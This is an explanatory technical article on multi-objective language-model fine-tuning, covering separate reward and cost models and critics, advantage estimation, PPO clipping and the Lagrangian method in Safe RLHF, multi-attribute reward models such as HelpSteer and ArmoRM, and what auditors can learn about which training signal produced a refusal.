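# Separate reward and cost critics in multi-objective language-model fine-tuning

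## What a reward model, a critic and an advantage are, and what would count as a trace

In fine-tuning, developers take a language model that can already continue text and train it towards the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of fine-tuning, people compare the model's responses, a second network learns to predict those comparisons, and training then raises the probability of responses that the second network scores highly. Developers usually have more than one aim, such as making an assistant useful and preventing it from helping people do harm, and these aims conflict on some requests. Some methods keep a separate scoring network and a separate running prediction of the score for each aim, and combine them only when updating the language model.

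If training handled helpfulness and harm separately, the finished model might still show signs of which one strengthened or weakened a given behaviour. Stating that idea precisely enough to test requires a few concepts from reinforcement learning, which one example can illustrate. A user asks how to open a neighbour's locked front door. One response gives full instructions, and the other declines and mentions that breaking in is a crime. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar pair to show the tension between the two goals, where the full answer ranks higher for helpfulness and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The scores for the pair below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

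### Policy, reference model and reward model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The product of the token probabilities in a response $y$ is $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of the whole response to a prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning researchers call the distribution $\pi$ the *policy* and use the same word for the model being trained. Before training, developers freeze a copy of the model as the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Suppose the reference model answers the question about the door in full half of the time and refuses the other half.

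A *reward model* is a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher for better. Annotators do not supply that number. They only choose the better of two responses, and the Bradley–Terry model links their choices to scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))$ over all recorded pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt $x$ doesn't change the predicted choices.

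Suppose the helpfulness model scores the full answer 2 and the refusal −1. The difference of 3 corresponds to a 95% chance that an annotator finds the full answer more helpful. Dai and colleagues train a second network, the *cost model*, on judgements of harm. A higher score means a more harmful response, and a score above zero means an unsafe one. Suppose the cost model scores the full answer 3 and the refusal −2.

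### Critic and advantage

The reward model scores a finished response, but training has to adjust the probability of every token, and a single score does not show which tokens contributed to it. A *critic* predicts, from the prompt and the tokens so far, the reward still to come. Developers train it to minimise the squared error between its prediction $V(s_t)$ at each point $s_t$ in the text and the reward that actually followed. A critic can be a separate network or a *value head*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes a value head as an output layer that turns the network's internal state into a single number instead of a score for every possible next token. Several value heads can share one network, including the policy's own.

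Before the first token of a response to the question about the door, an accurate reward critic predicts 0.5, the average of 2 and −1. An accurate cost critic also predicts 0.5, the average of 3 and −2.

The *advantage* of a token is the difference it makes to this expectation. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) defines it as $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after action $a$ in state $s$ and $V(s)$ is the expected reward before the action. A positive advantage means the action is better than what the policy does on average. Suppose every refusal opens with "Sorry" and every full answer with "First", so that the opening token determines the outcome.

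| | "First" (full answer) | "Sorry" (refusal) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, for helpfulness | 2 | −1 |
| Cost, for harm | 3 | −2 |
| Reward advantage | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Cost advantage | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Reward advantage minus cost advantage | −1.0 | +1.0 |

When both objectives have equal weight, as in the last row, training makes the refusal more likely even though it is the less helpful response. *Safe RLHF* instead uses a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the weight on cost during training.

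In practice the critic is never fully accurate, and the estimate of the advantage has to allow for that. Schulman and colleagues start from the prediction error at each step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards, which language-model training commonly sets to 1. *Generalized advantage estimation* adds up these errors with shrinking weights:

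$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\kappa)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\kappa)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The literature writes $\kappa$ as λ, which also stands for the Lagrange multiplier. With $\kappa = 0$, the estimate relies on the critic's next prediction, which keeps random variation low but introduces bias wherever the critic is wrong. With $\kappa = 1$, it uses the rewards that arrived, minus $V(s_t)$, which avoids that bias but adds much more variation. If a poor reward critic still predicted 0.5 after "Sorry", $\kappa = 0$ would give that token an advantage of 0 and assign the negative advantage to a later token, while $\kappa = 1$ would still give "Sorry" −1.5. So even a separate advantage is only an estimate of what an objective contributed at a given token.

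When there are several objectives, the same formulas apply to each one separately. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) gives its critic one head per reward component, trains the heads together on the sum of their squared errors, and computes a separate $\delta_t$ and $\hat{A}_t$ for each component.

### The policy update

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) writes the common training methods in one form. Each update follows the gradient of a token's log-probability, multiplied by a number called the gradient coefficient, which sets the size and sign of the change. In methods with a critic, the advantage serves as this coefficient.

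Large updates can ruin a policy, because the advantages describe the policy that produced the responses and become misleading once the policy has moved far away. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limits the step. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the batch. PPO maximises the average of

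$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

where clip holds $\rho_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an advantage of +1.0, "Sorry" can gain from this batch until its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, after which its gradient is zero. "First", with −1.0, stops falling at 0.4. If an update has moved a token the wrong way, the clip does not apply and the full gradient can bring it back. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with no limit at all. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clip but replaces the critic with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt.

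Clipping restrains each round of updates, but many small rounds can still carry the policy a long way. Training from human feedback therefore also charges a price for distance from the frozen reference model, the KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are). As Wang and colleagues describe it, PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token before estimating the advantage:

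$$r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Summing the logarithm over a response gives the response's *log-ratio*. If the policy starts by refusing half the time and ends up refusing 80% of the time, the refusal has a log-ratio of log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 and the full answer has one of log(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92. The penalty pulls the policy back towards its original behaviour, whatever that was, so it is a further influence on the policy, separate from helpfulness and harm.

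### Three places where objectives can stay apart

Developers can keep objectives separate in the judgements and reward models, in the critics and advantages, or in the policy itself. Separation at one stage does not imply separation at the next. For example, developers may collect separate judgements of helpfulness and harm and train a separate reward model on each, but then add the two scores and train one critic on the sum, so that the training signal no longer separates the two objectives.

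Separate critics postpone the merger of the reward signals, and they can improve training. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on image generators, compared one value head per reward with a single head for all rewards. The separate heads did better on each of the three rewards, and the paper suggests that they reduce interference between objectives with different scales and meanings. This improvement in training doesn't show what, if anything, the trained generator retains of the separation.

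Separation inside the policy would mean that identifiable parts of the network, or patterns in its internal activity, depended on one objective's signal and not on the other's. No arrangement of critics guarantees this. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing methods by whether they combine objectives as rewards, advantages or gradients, and notes that the separate signals all guide the same policy. Its own method keeps a separate gradient for each reward almost to the end, then reconciles the gradients into one update to one set of weights. Different internal features also don't imply separate critics. A policy trained on a single summed score might still process dangerous and harmless requests through different features because the requests differ in content.

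### Traces, records and guesses

A *trace* here is information in the trained policy that shows which objective's signal reinforced or suppressed a behaviour. A *record* is information about those signals kept outside the policy, such as training logs, saved critics, and the reward and cost models. A developer with good records can know why refusals became common even if the policy contains no trace of the reason.

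Trained weights can carry information about their history. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with that of their originals on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. When the researchers decoded the average difference into words or added it back into the model, the results pointed to the subject of the training data. An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the effect. These traces reveal what a model was trained on, so if a model were trained on burglary questions under two reward signals, they could show that the subject was burglary without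 showing which signal favoured refusal.

A model's refusal of a dangerous request can't fill that gap, because training can produce the same refusal without a separate harm signal. Consider a second training run with no cost model, in which the annotators who judged helpfulness disliked instructions for burglary. The reward model therefore gives the refusal 1 and the full answer −1. The critic predicts 0, so "Sorry" receives an advantage of +1.0, the same as the combined figure in the table. Both runs push the policy equally strongly towards the refusal, so inferring from it that a harm signal was present would be wrong for the second run. Evidence of a trace has to differ between the two runs. Since the updates on this prompt match, that evidence would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from other prompts or from the effects of a cost critic that shares layers with the policy.

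Three separate questions hide in "why does the model refuse?":

- *Did the behaviour change?* A comparison with the reference model answers this: refusals rose from 50% to 80%.
- *Which signal changed it?* In the original run the harm signal pushed "Sorry" up by 2.5 while the helpfulness signal pushed it down by 1.5.
- *What would have happened without that signal?* In the original run, helpfulness alone would have made refusals rarer. But had the annotators of helpfulness also marked down burglary instructions, refusals could have risen without any cost model, even though the harm signal did contribute.

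Answering the last question also takes more than subtracting one column of advantages from another, because without the harm signal the policy would have produced different responses from early on, and the critics, trained on those responses, would have made different predictions. A firm answer requires another training run, or a good approximation to one.

### What an investigator can see

How far anyone can get with these questions depends on access. Four levels matter here, each including the ones above it.

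| The investigator holds | What this gives in the example |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | The present refusal rate; no measure of change unless an earlier version is also open to queries |
| Weights and reference model | The log-ratio of any response and differences in internal activity: how far behaviour changed, and the material in which a trace would have to lie |
| Reward and cost models as well | What each objective favours: 2 against −1 for helpfulness, 3 against −2 for harm, but not how much weight each had in training |
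| Full training logs | The separate advantages and the weight on cost at each step; with data and code, also the means to repeat the run without one signal |

The literature on auditing AI systems makes similar distinctions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (some internal information), white-box access (weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune) and "outside-the-box" access (code, data and documentation). Outside-the-box access lets auditors trace a problem back to a developer's decision. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also separates access to a model from information about it, and reports that outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

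Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an audit needs at least black-box access but often doesn't need access to the entire training process. This is reasonable for checking whether a system's behaviour meets a standard, but not for identifying which signal produced the behaviour, because different signals can produce policies that refuse equally often.

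Outsiders are also least likely to think of requesting the materials for the table's two lower rows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists kinds of access a company could grant, including weights, checkpoint histories, training documentation and training run records. The list does not mention reward models or critics, though the paper describes it as non-exhaustive.

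## Collecting separate judgements and training a model for each

Each critic needs its own reward to predict, and those rewards are based on human judgements. An annotator who picks the better of two responses overall has weighed usefulness against danger, but the choice doesn't show how. Dai and colleagues therefore ask annotators to judge the two qualities separately and train a model on each set of judgements.

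### Two judgements instead of one

In *Safe RLHF*, annotators first check each prompt and response together against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation, self-harm and property crime. They label the response safe only if it poses no risk in any category. They then compare responses to the same prompt and rank them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

When Dai and colleagues asked for separate judgements, annotators agreed on 69.00% of those about helpfulness and 66.53% of those about safety. When they asked for a single overall preference, agreement was 61.65%. Random choices between two responses would agree about half the time, so the improvement is real but modest. The gap was larger in the researchers' own spot checks, where they approved at least 90% of the separate judgements and fewer than 80% of the combined ones. Part of that gap arose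 because they accepted a batch of separate judgements only if it reached 90% approval.

A larger dataset from the same group gives weaker support for separating the judgements. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, used the two-stage process to collect 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct question–answer pairs, along with 361,903 comparisons for each ranking. Annotators agreed on 81.68% of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but on only 62.39% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of the harmlessness comparisons. The last two figures are close to the agreement rate Dai and colleagues found for a combined judgement. The data differ, so this doesn't refute their comparison, but it shows that rankings can be noisy even when each covers one quality.

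Collecting the two judgements separately also doesn't guarantee that they are independent. The *BeaverTails* annotators could see each response's safety label while ranking it for helpfulness, so an "unsafe" label might have lowered a response's ranking and introduced some of the harm signal into the helpfulness data. Ji and colleagues found no significant correlation between their reward model's scores and the safety labels, which suggests that the annotators mostly kept harm out of their helpfulness rankings. The harmlessness ranking, by contrast, depends on the labels by design, because a rule places every safe response above every unsafe one.

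### A cost model with a meaningful zero

Dai and colleagues train the reward model on the helpfulness rankings with the Bradley–Terry loss. That loss uses only differences between scores, so it can't fix the point at which a response becomes unsafe. *Safe RLHF* needs that point, because its policy training tries to keep the average cost below a limit. The cost model's loss for a pair of responses therefore uses the safety labels as well as the ranking:

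$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_h) - C(x,y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(x,y_h)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the cost, $y_h$ the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one. The sign $s$ is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, with "more harmful" in place of "better". The other two terms push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it.

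Dai and colleagues show that the label terms are comparisons too. They imagine a response $y_0$ on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator finds $y$ more harmful than $y_0$ is $\sigma(C(x,y) - 0) = \sigma(C(x,y))$. Labelling $y$ unsafe is therefore the same as ranking it more harmful than $y_0$, and labelling it safe is the same as ranking it less harmful. Nobody has to write the borderline response, since only its cost enters the formula.

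The invented costs for the question about the door were 3 for the full answer and −2 for the refusal. The model then gives a 95% chance that the full answer is more harmful than the borderline response, and a 12% chance that the refusal is. The table compares the loss for these costs with the loss after adding 4 to both.

| Cost of full answer and refusal | Ranking term | Label term, full answer | Label term, refusal | Total loss |
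|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 | 0.007 | 0.049 | 0.127 | 0.18 |
| 7 and 2 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 2.127 | 2.13 |

The ranking term is the same in both rows. Only the label terms penalise the second model for placing a refusal on the unsafe side of zero.

*Safe RLHF* repeats the cycle of annotation, model training and policy training three times. On held-out comparisons, the models reached these accuracies:

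| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: which response is more helpful | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% |
| Cost model: which response is more harmful | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Cost model: safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

Both models rank about one pair in four incorrectly. The safe-or-unsafe classification became less accurate after the first round. At that point, the researchers began adding prompts written to provoke failures, and the responses came from a policy that had already been through safety training. The drop may have occurred because these cases were harder.

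Dai and colleagues also tested whether the ranking term is necessary. They replaced the cost model with an ordinary safety classifier and used its raw output as the cost. Policy training then improved harmlessness much less, though they show this only in a graph. Ji and colleagues give numbers for a similar test with 14 classifiers, one per category of harm. GPT-4 compared each trained policy with Alpaca-7B, the model from which training started:

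| Source of the cost | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model trained on rankings and labels | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Highest of the 14 classifier probabilities | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Mean of the 14 classifier probabilities | 69.43% | 59.07% |

Unlike a yes-or-no label, a ranking can distinguish a vague hint from a complete set of instructions when both are unsafe. This gives policy training a direction for improvement even among responses that would get the same label. Another policy, trained on a single combined preference, won 65.07% of comparisons on helpfulness and 68.64% on harmlessness. That policy also used a different training algorithm, which weakens the result as evidence for separating the judgements.

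### Fourteen kinds of harm, one label

The cost model's loss includes a sign for each response but not the type of harm, so burglary instructions and a leaked home address both enter it as +1. The rankings add information about how harmful responses are, but not about the type of harm. During reinforcement learning, the cost critic can therefore learn only how harmful a response is likely to be overall, and its advantages can't separate an aversion to property crime from an aversion to privacy violations.

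The training signal does not distinguish between categories of harm, even though the annotation data records them. A developer who keeps that data can look up why annotators called a given response unsafe. The cost model may also represent different harms differently in its internal layers, since it processes the full text.

Training a separate classifier for each of the fourteen harm categories keeps the categories distinct until the classifiers' outputs are combined into a single cost. If that cost is the highest of their probabilities, a developer can log which category set it. The classifiers performed poorly, but Ji and colleagues had also removed the rankings, so the results don't show that keeping categories separate is harmful. A fairer test would train one cost model per category on rankings of that harm alone. This would need far more annotation, and the categories would still overlap,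 since the labels for discrimination and hate speech have a correlation of 0.408. The number of flagged categories is also a poor guide to severity, which Ji and colleagues suggest is why averaging the probabilities worked less well than taking the highest.

### Several scores from one network

*Safe RLHF* trains two complete networks. A *multi-attribute reward model* instead uses one network to process the response, with a small output head for each quality. The best-documented examples come from Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, in which people rate responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The first, *HelpSteer* (2023), has 37,120 rated responses, according to *ORBIT* (2026), a later paper on steering models towards such attributes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) added preference data across more tasks and languages.

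*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the second dataset and the reward models trained on it. At least three annotators rated each response, compared with one in the first dataset. The researchers discarded about half of the annotations, which left 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. A single linear layer turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into five numbers, and training minimises the squared difference between these and the human ratings. The fixed rating scale makes scores comparable across prompts, as the zero does in the cost model.

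RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. A model built on Llama 3 70B reached 88.8% on this benchmark, while the same base model reached only 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer ratings. Both versions had five attributes, so separate outputs alone don't make a good reward model. The quality of the ratings probably accounts for much of the difference.

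Policy training usually needs one number. For theirs, Wang, Dong and colleagues used

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence},$$

with weights that best separated the better responses from the worse ones on RewardBench prompts. Complexity and verbosity have no weight at all. Anyone who knows the weights and has the five scores can work out what each attribute contributed to the total.

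With fixed weights, safety counts as much when a user asks for help with algebra as when a user asks for burglary instructions. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) makes the weights depend on the prompt. Its model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 attributes drawn from eight datasets. A small *gating network* reads the prompt and gives each attribute a weight. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Suppose there are only two attributes, and the full answer about the door scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while the refusal scores 0.2 and 0.9. If the gating network gives safety a weight of 0.7, the refusal totals 0.69 and the full answer 0.34. If safety has a weight of 0.1, the full answer totals 0.82 and the refusal 0.27. To explain a total, a developer needs the gating network's output for that prompt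 as well as the attribute scores.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model that supplied its main network. Most of the gain came on difficult chat and reasoning tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate attributes, because ArmoRM also learned from additional ratings and preference data.

Newer systems use the same basic design. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write peer-review questions and rewards it for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. Its reward model keeps a 20-billion-parameter language model frozen and trains only a separate head for each attribute. The heads matched expert judgements 70%, 76% and 70% of the time, while GPT-5 without special training averaged 53%. Each head outputs 0 or 1, and the reward is the sum. When a question receives a reward of 2, the policy cannot tell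 from the reward which of the three qualities is missing.

*Pragma-VL* (2026), a paper on image-and-text models, compared reward-model designs by the policies they produced. Training with a single-head reward model left the policy performing far worse than before. A sequential design first learns the attributes and then computes the overall preference from their scores, which makes it easier to explain than a design with parallel heads, but it brought only marginal gains. The parallel design did better.

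### Attributes that overlap

Separate heads help explain a policy only if they measure different things. In the HelpSteer ratings, two of the most important attributes measure nearly the same thing. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness and the agreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement).

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Annotator agreement, HelpSteer2 |
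|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

A correlation of 0.94 means either rating accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other. Critics trained on the two scores would produce similar advantages for most responses, so it would be hard to tell whether helpfulness or correctness had reinforced a behaviour. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that once nearly all responses are coherent, their usefulness depends more on factual accuracy. The rating scales also overlap. *HelpSteer* gives the lowest correctness mark to a response that doesn't attempt the task, so a refusal would score badly on both scales.

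An attribute's scores can also reflect a quality that annotators weren't asked to rate. HelpSteer2 has no safety attribute, yet the 70B model trained on it chose the preferred response in 92.8% of RewardBench's safety tasks. Wang, Dong and colleagues think annotators may implicitly associate helpfulness with safety. A developer who trained a policy on these scores could reinforce refusals with no separate harm score to log.

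Length causes a different kind of overlap. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's attribute scores rise strongly with verbosity, so any non-negative weighting would favour long responses. They subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute,

$$r_i' = r_i - b_i\, r_{\text{verbose}},$$

and choose $b_i$ so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. On other data some correlation may remain. *BiasReducer* (2026) takes a related approach inside the network. It finds the direction in the internal state that varies with an unwanted attribute and edits the reward head along that direction, as far as a fixed limit on lost accuracy allows.

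Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared ArmoRM with Skywork, a reward model of the same size with a single score, to test whether a multi-attribute model also keeps qualities apart internally. For each of four qualities, Nadaf listed the ten layer components that contributed most to the score. Any two lists overlapped by 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork, but by only 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM. This suggests more specialised processing in ArmoRM, though a component's contribution was a poor guide to its importance. When Nadaf swapped components' activity between a better and a worse response, using one pair of responses per quality, the effects on the score did not match the contributions in either model. The directions that represent the four qualities also remained aligned in ArmoRM, with cosine similarities between 0.34 and 0.95, where 0 means unrelated directions.

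### When a cost model reacts to words

A cost model can be separate from the reward model and still measure something other than harm. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the *Safe RLHF* cost model responds more to alarming words than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response says this isn't possible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model gives this response a score of 0.80, where any score above zero means unsafe. It also gives 0.70 to a refusal that calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

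Their larger tests gave similar results. XSTest is a benchmark with 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Human judges found that a *Safe RLHF* policy answered 221 of the harmless prompts appropriately and correctly refused 179 of the harmful ones. The cost model accepted only 18 of those answers and 14 of those refusals. On 1,000 examples from *Safe RLHF*'s test data, it flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones.

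That is an accuracy of 58%, which is hard to reconcile with the 84% to 96% that Dai and colleagues report. Pandit and colleagues don't explain the difference. A shifted zero point could produce this pattern. If every score were too high by a similar amount, the model would catch all unsafe responses and flag most safe ones, even if it ranked them well. The lock-picking example suggests sensitivity to keywords, but the counts don't show whether that or a shifted zero point caused the errors. Scoring the same response with and without the alarming word would test keyword sensitivity directly.

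Pandit and colleagues also blame the loss function. With $K$ responses to a prompt there are $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ labels, so they argue that the ranking terms can outweigh the label terms and push a safe response's cost above zero. In their example, a very safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and annotators consistently rank another safe response as slightly more harmful. With five responses there are two ranking terms for every label term, and the loss is lowest when the second response's cost is about +0.1.

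However, Dai and colleagues' loss includes the labels again in every comparison. The second response then has one label term for each ranking term, and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a cost of −0.9/2 = −0.45, which is still safe. The ranking moves the score towards zero but can't make it positive in this example.

Pandit and colleagues propose replacing the ranked cost model with a classifier trained only on safe-or-unsafe labels. Their 2,500 training examples deliberately include harmless responses with alarming words. When they changed only the cost model and kept *Safe RLHF*'s policy training, the share of responses that human reviewers judged safe rose from 64.0% to 75.3%. This seems to contradict the earlier experiments, in which classifiers did worse than the ranked cost model, but the training data and the definition of harm differ. Pandit and colleagues label any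 information with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. They also took the test prompts from their own collection. The results support including harmless uses of alarming words in the training data more clearly than they support abandoning rankings.

If a cost model penalises the word "lockpick", policy training will discourage harmless fiction about burglars. The training logs will show that the cost signal caused the change, but a developer would have to test the cost model to discover that it was responding to the word.

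## Training with a reward critic, a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier

Once the reward and cost models are ready, policy training can begin. Ideally the policy would earn as much reward as possible and never give a response with a cost above zero. Training can't enforce this for every response a language model might write, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead:

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0,$$

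$$J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)], \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, and both averages run over the training prompts and the policy's own responses. The constant $d$ sets a safety margin. With $d = 3$, for example, the average cost must be −3 or lower.

The Lagrangian method turns this limit into a price:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

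The multiplier λ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost in the training objective. While the average cost exceeds the limit, $J_C$ is positive and λ rises, so harmful responses are penalized more heavily. Once the policy meets the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. Training alternates between small updates to the policy and to λ.

Suppose the question about the neighbour's door is the only prompt, the cost limit $d$ is 0 and there is no KL penalty. If the policy refuses with probability $p$, its average reward is $2 - 3p$ and its average cost is $3 - 5p$. The limit requires $p$ to be at least 0.6. Since refusing lowers the reward, the best policy within the limit refuses exactly 60% of the time and gives burglary instructions the other 40%. At λ = 0.6, the full answer and the refusal have the same reward minus λ times cost. A lower λ favours the full answer, and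 a higher λ favours the refusal.

### One training step

In each step of *Safe RLHF*, the policy generates two responses to every prompt in a batch. The reward and cost models score the finished responses. Each score counts as the reward or cost of the last token, and all earlier tokens get zero.

Dai and colleagues then split the KL penalty between the two signals. Writing $k_t$ for a token's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, they use

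$$\hat r_t = r_t - \tfrac{\beta}{2} k_t, \qquad \hat c_t = c_t + \tfrac{\beta}{2} k_t.$$

Moving away from the reference model therefore lowers the reward and raises the cost. The reason for the split appears when the two signals come together:

$$\frac{\hat r_t - \lambda \hat c_t}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r_t - \lambda c_t}{1+\lambda} - \tfrac{\beta}{2} k_t$$

The KL penalty keeps the same strength whatever the value of λ. As a side effect, the cost critic learns to predict distance from the reference model as well as harm, so a developer who logs the cost advantages would have to remove the KL part to see the harm signal alone.

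According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), actor-critic methods with safety limits usually learn one critic for reward and one for cost, and the policy update increases the reward advantage and decreases the cost advantage. In *Safe RLHF*, both critics are separate networks from the policy. A copy of the launch script by PKU-Alignment, the group behind the method, loads the policy, the reward critic and the cost critic as three models. By default, the reward critic starts with the weights of the reward model and the cost critic with those of the cost model. Training also uses frozen reward, cost and reference models, for a total of six networks of about seven billion parameters each.

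Because the cost critic and the policy are separate networks, training the critic changes only the critic, and the harm signal reaches the policy only through the advantages. If the cost critic were a value head on the policy, training it would also change layers that the policy uses.

Generalized advantage estimation gives each token a reward advantage $\hat A^r$ and a cost advantage $\hat A^c$, and the policy update combines them as

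$$\hat A_t = \frac{\hat A^r_t - \lambda \hat A^c_t}{1+\lambda}.$$

For the question about the door, with refusals at 50%, the combined advantage depends on λ as follows:

| λ | "First" (full answer) | "Sorry" (refusal) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 5 | −1.83 | +1.83 |

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ means that λ affects the balance between the objectives more than the size of the step. Without the division, the figures in the last row would be −11 and +11, so raising λ would also make the updates much larger.

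Dai and colleagues also add a supervised loss on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with example answers, to the policy's update. Developers commonly add such a loss to stop reinforcement learning from degrading the model's general ability. Some of the final policy's behaviour may therefore come from imitating these examples rather than from either critic.

### Clipping before or after combining

PPO can apply its clip to each objective separately or to their combination. The equations in *Safe RLHF* define one clipped loss for reward and one for cost, then combine the two losses. The code of OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning methods, combines the advantages first and passes the result to the clipped loss. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) also combines first, though without dividing by $1+\lambda$. The *Safe RLHF*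 launch script sets the clip range but not the order of clipping and combining.

Whether the advantages are combined before or after clipping affects what the clip restrains. With λ = 1 and the clip range of 0.1 from the *Safe RLHF* experiments, combining them first gives "Sorry" an advantage of +0.5, and its probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.55 before its gradient becomes zero.

The equations in *Safe RLHF* do not stop the probability of "Sorry" at 0.55, because they use the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values for both objectives. That is right for reward, which training increases, but it puts the limit on the wrong side for cost, which training decreases. Above 0.55, the reward term still pushes the probability down with a strength of 1.5 and the cost term still pushes it up with a strength of 2.5, so it keeps rising. Using the larger value for cost would restore the limit. The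 error may be only in the paper's notation and not in the training code, but anyone implementing the method from the paper should combine the advantages before clipping or correct the cost term.

### How λ changes

Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of λ:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k)$$

α is the learning rate for λ. They estimate $J_C$ with a moving average of the cost scores, which the launch script computes over 128 responses.

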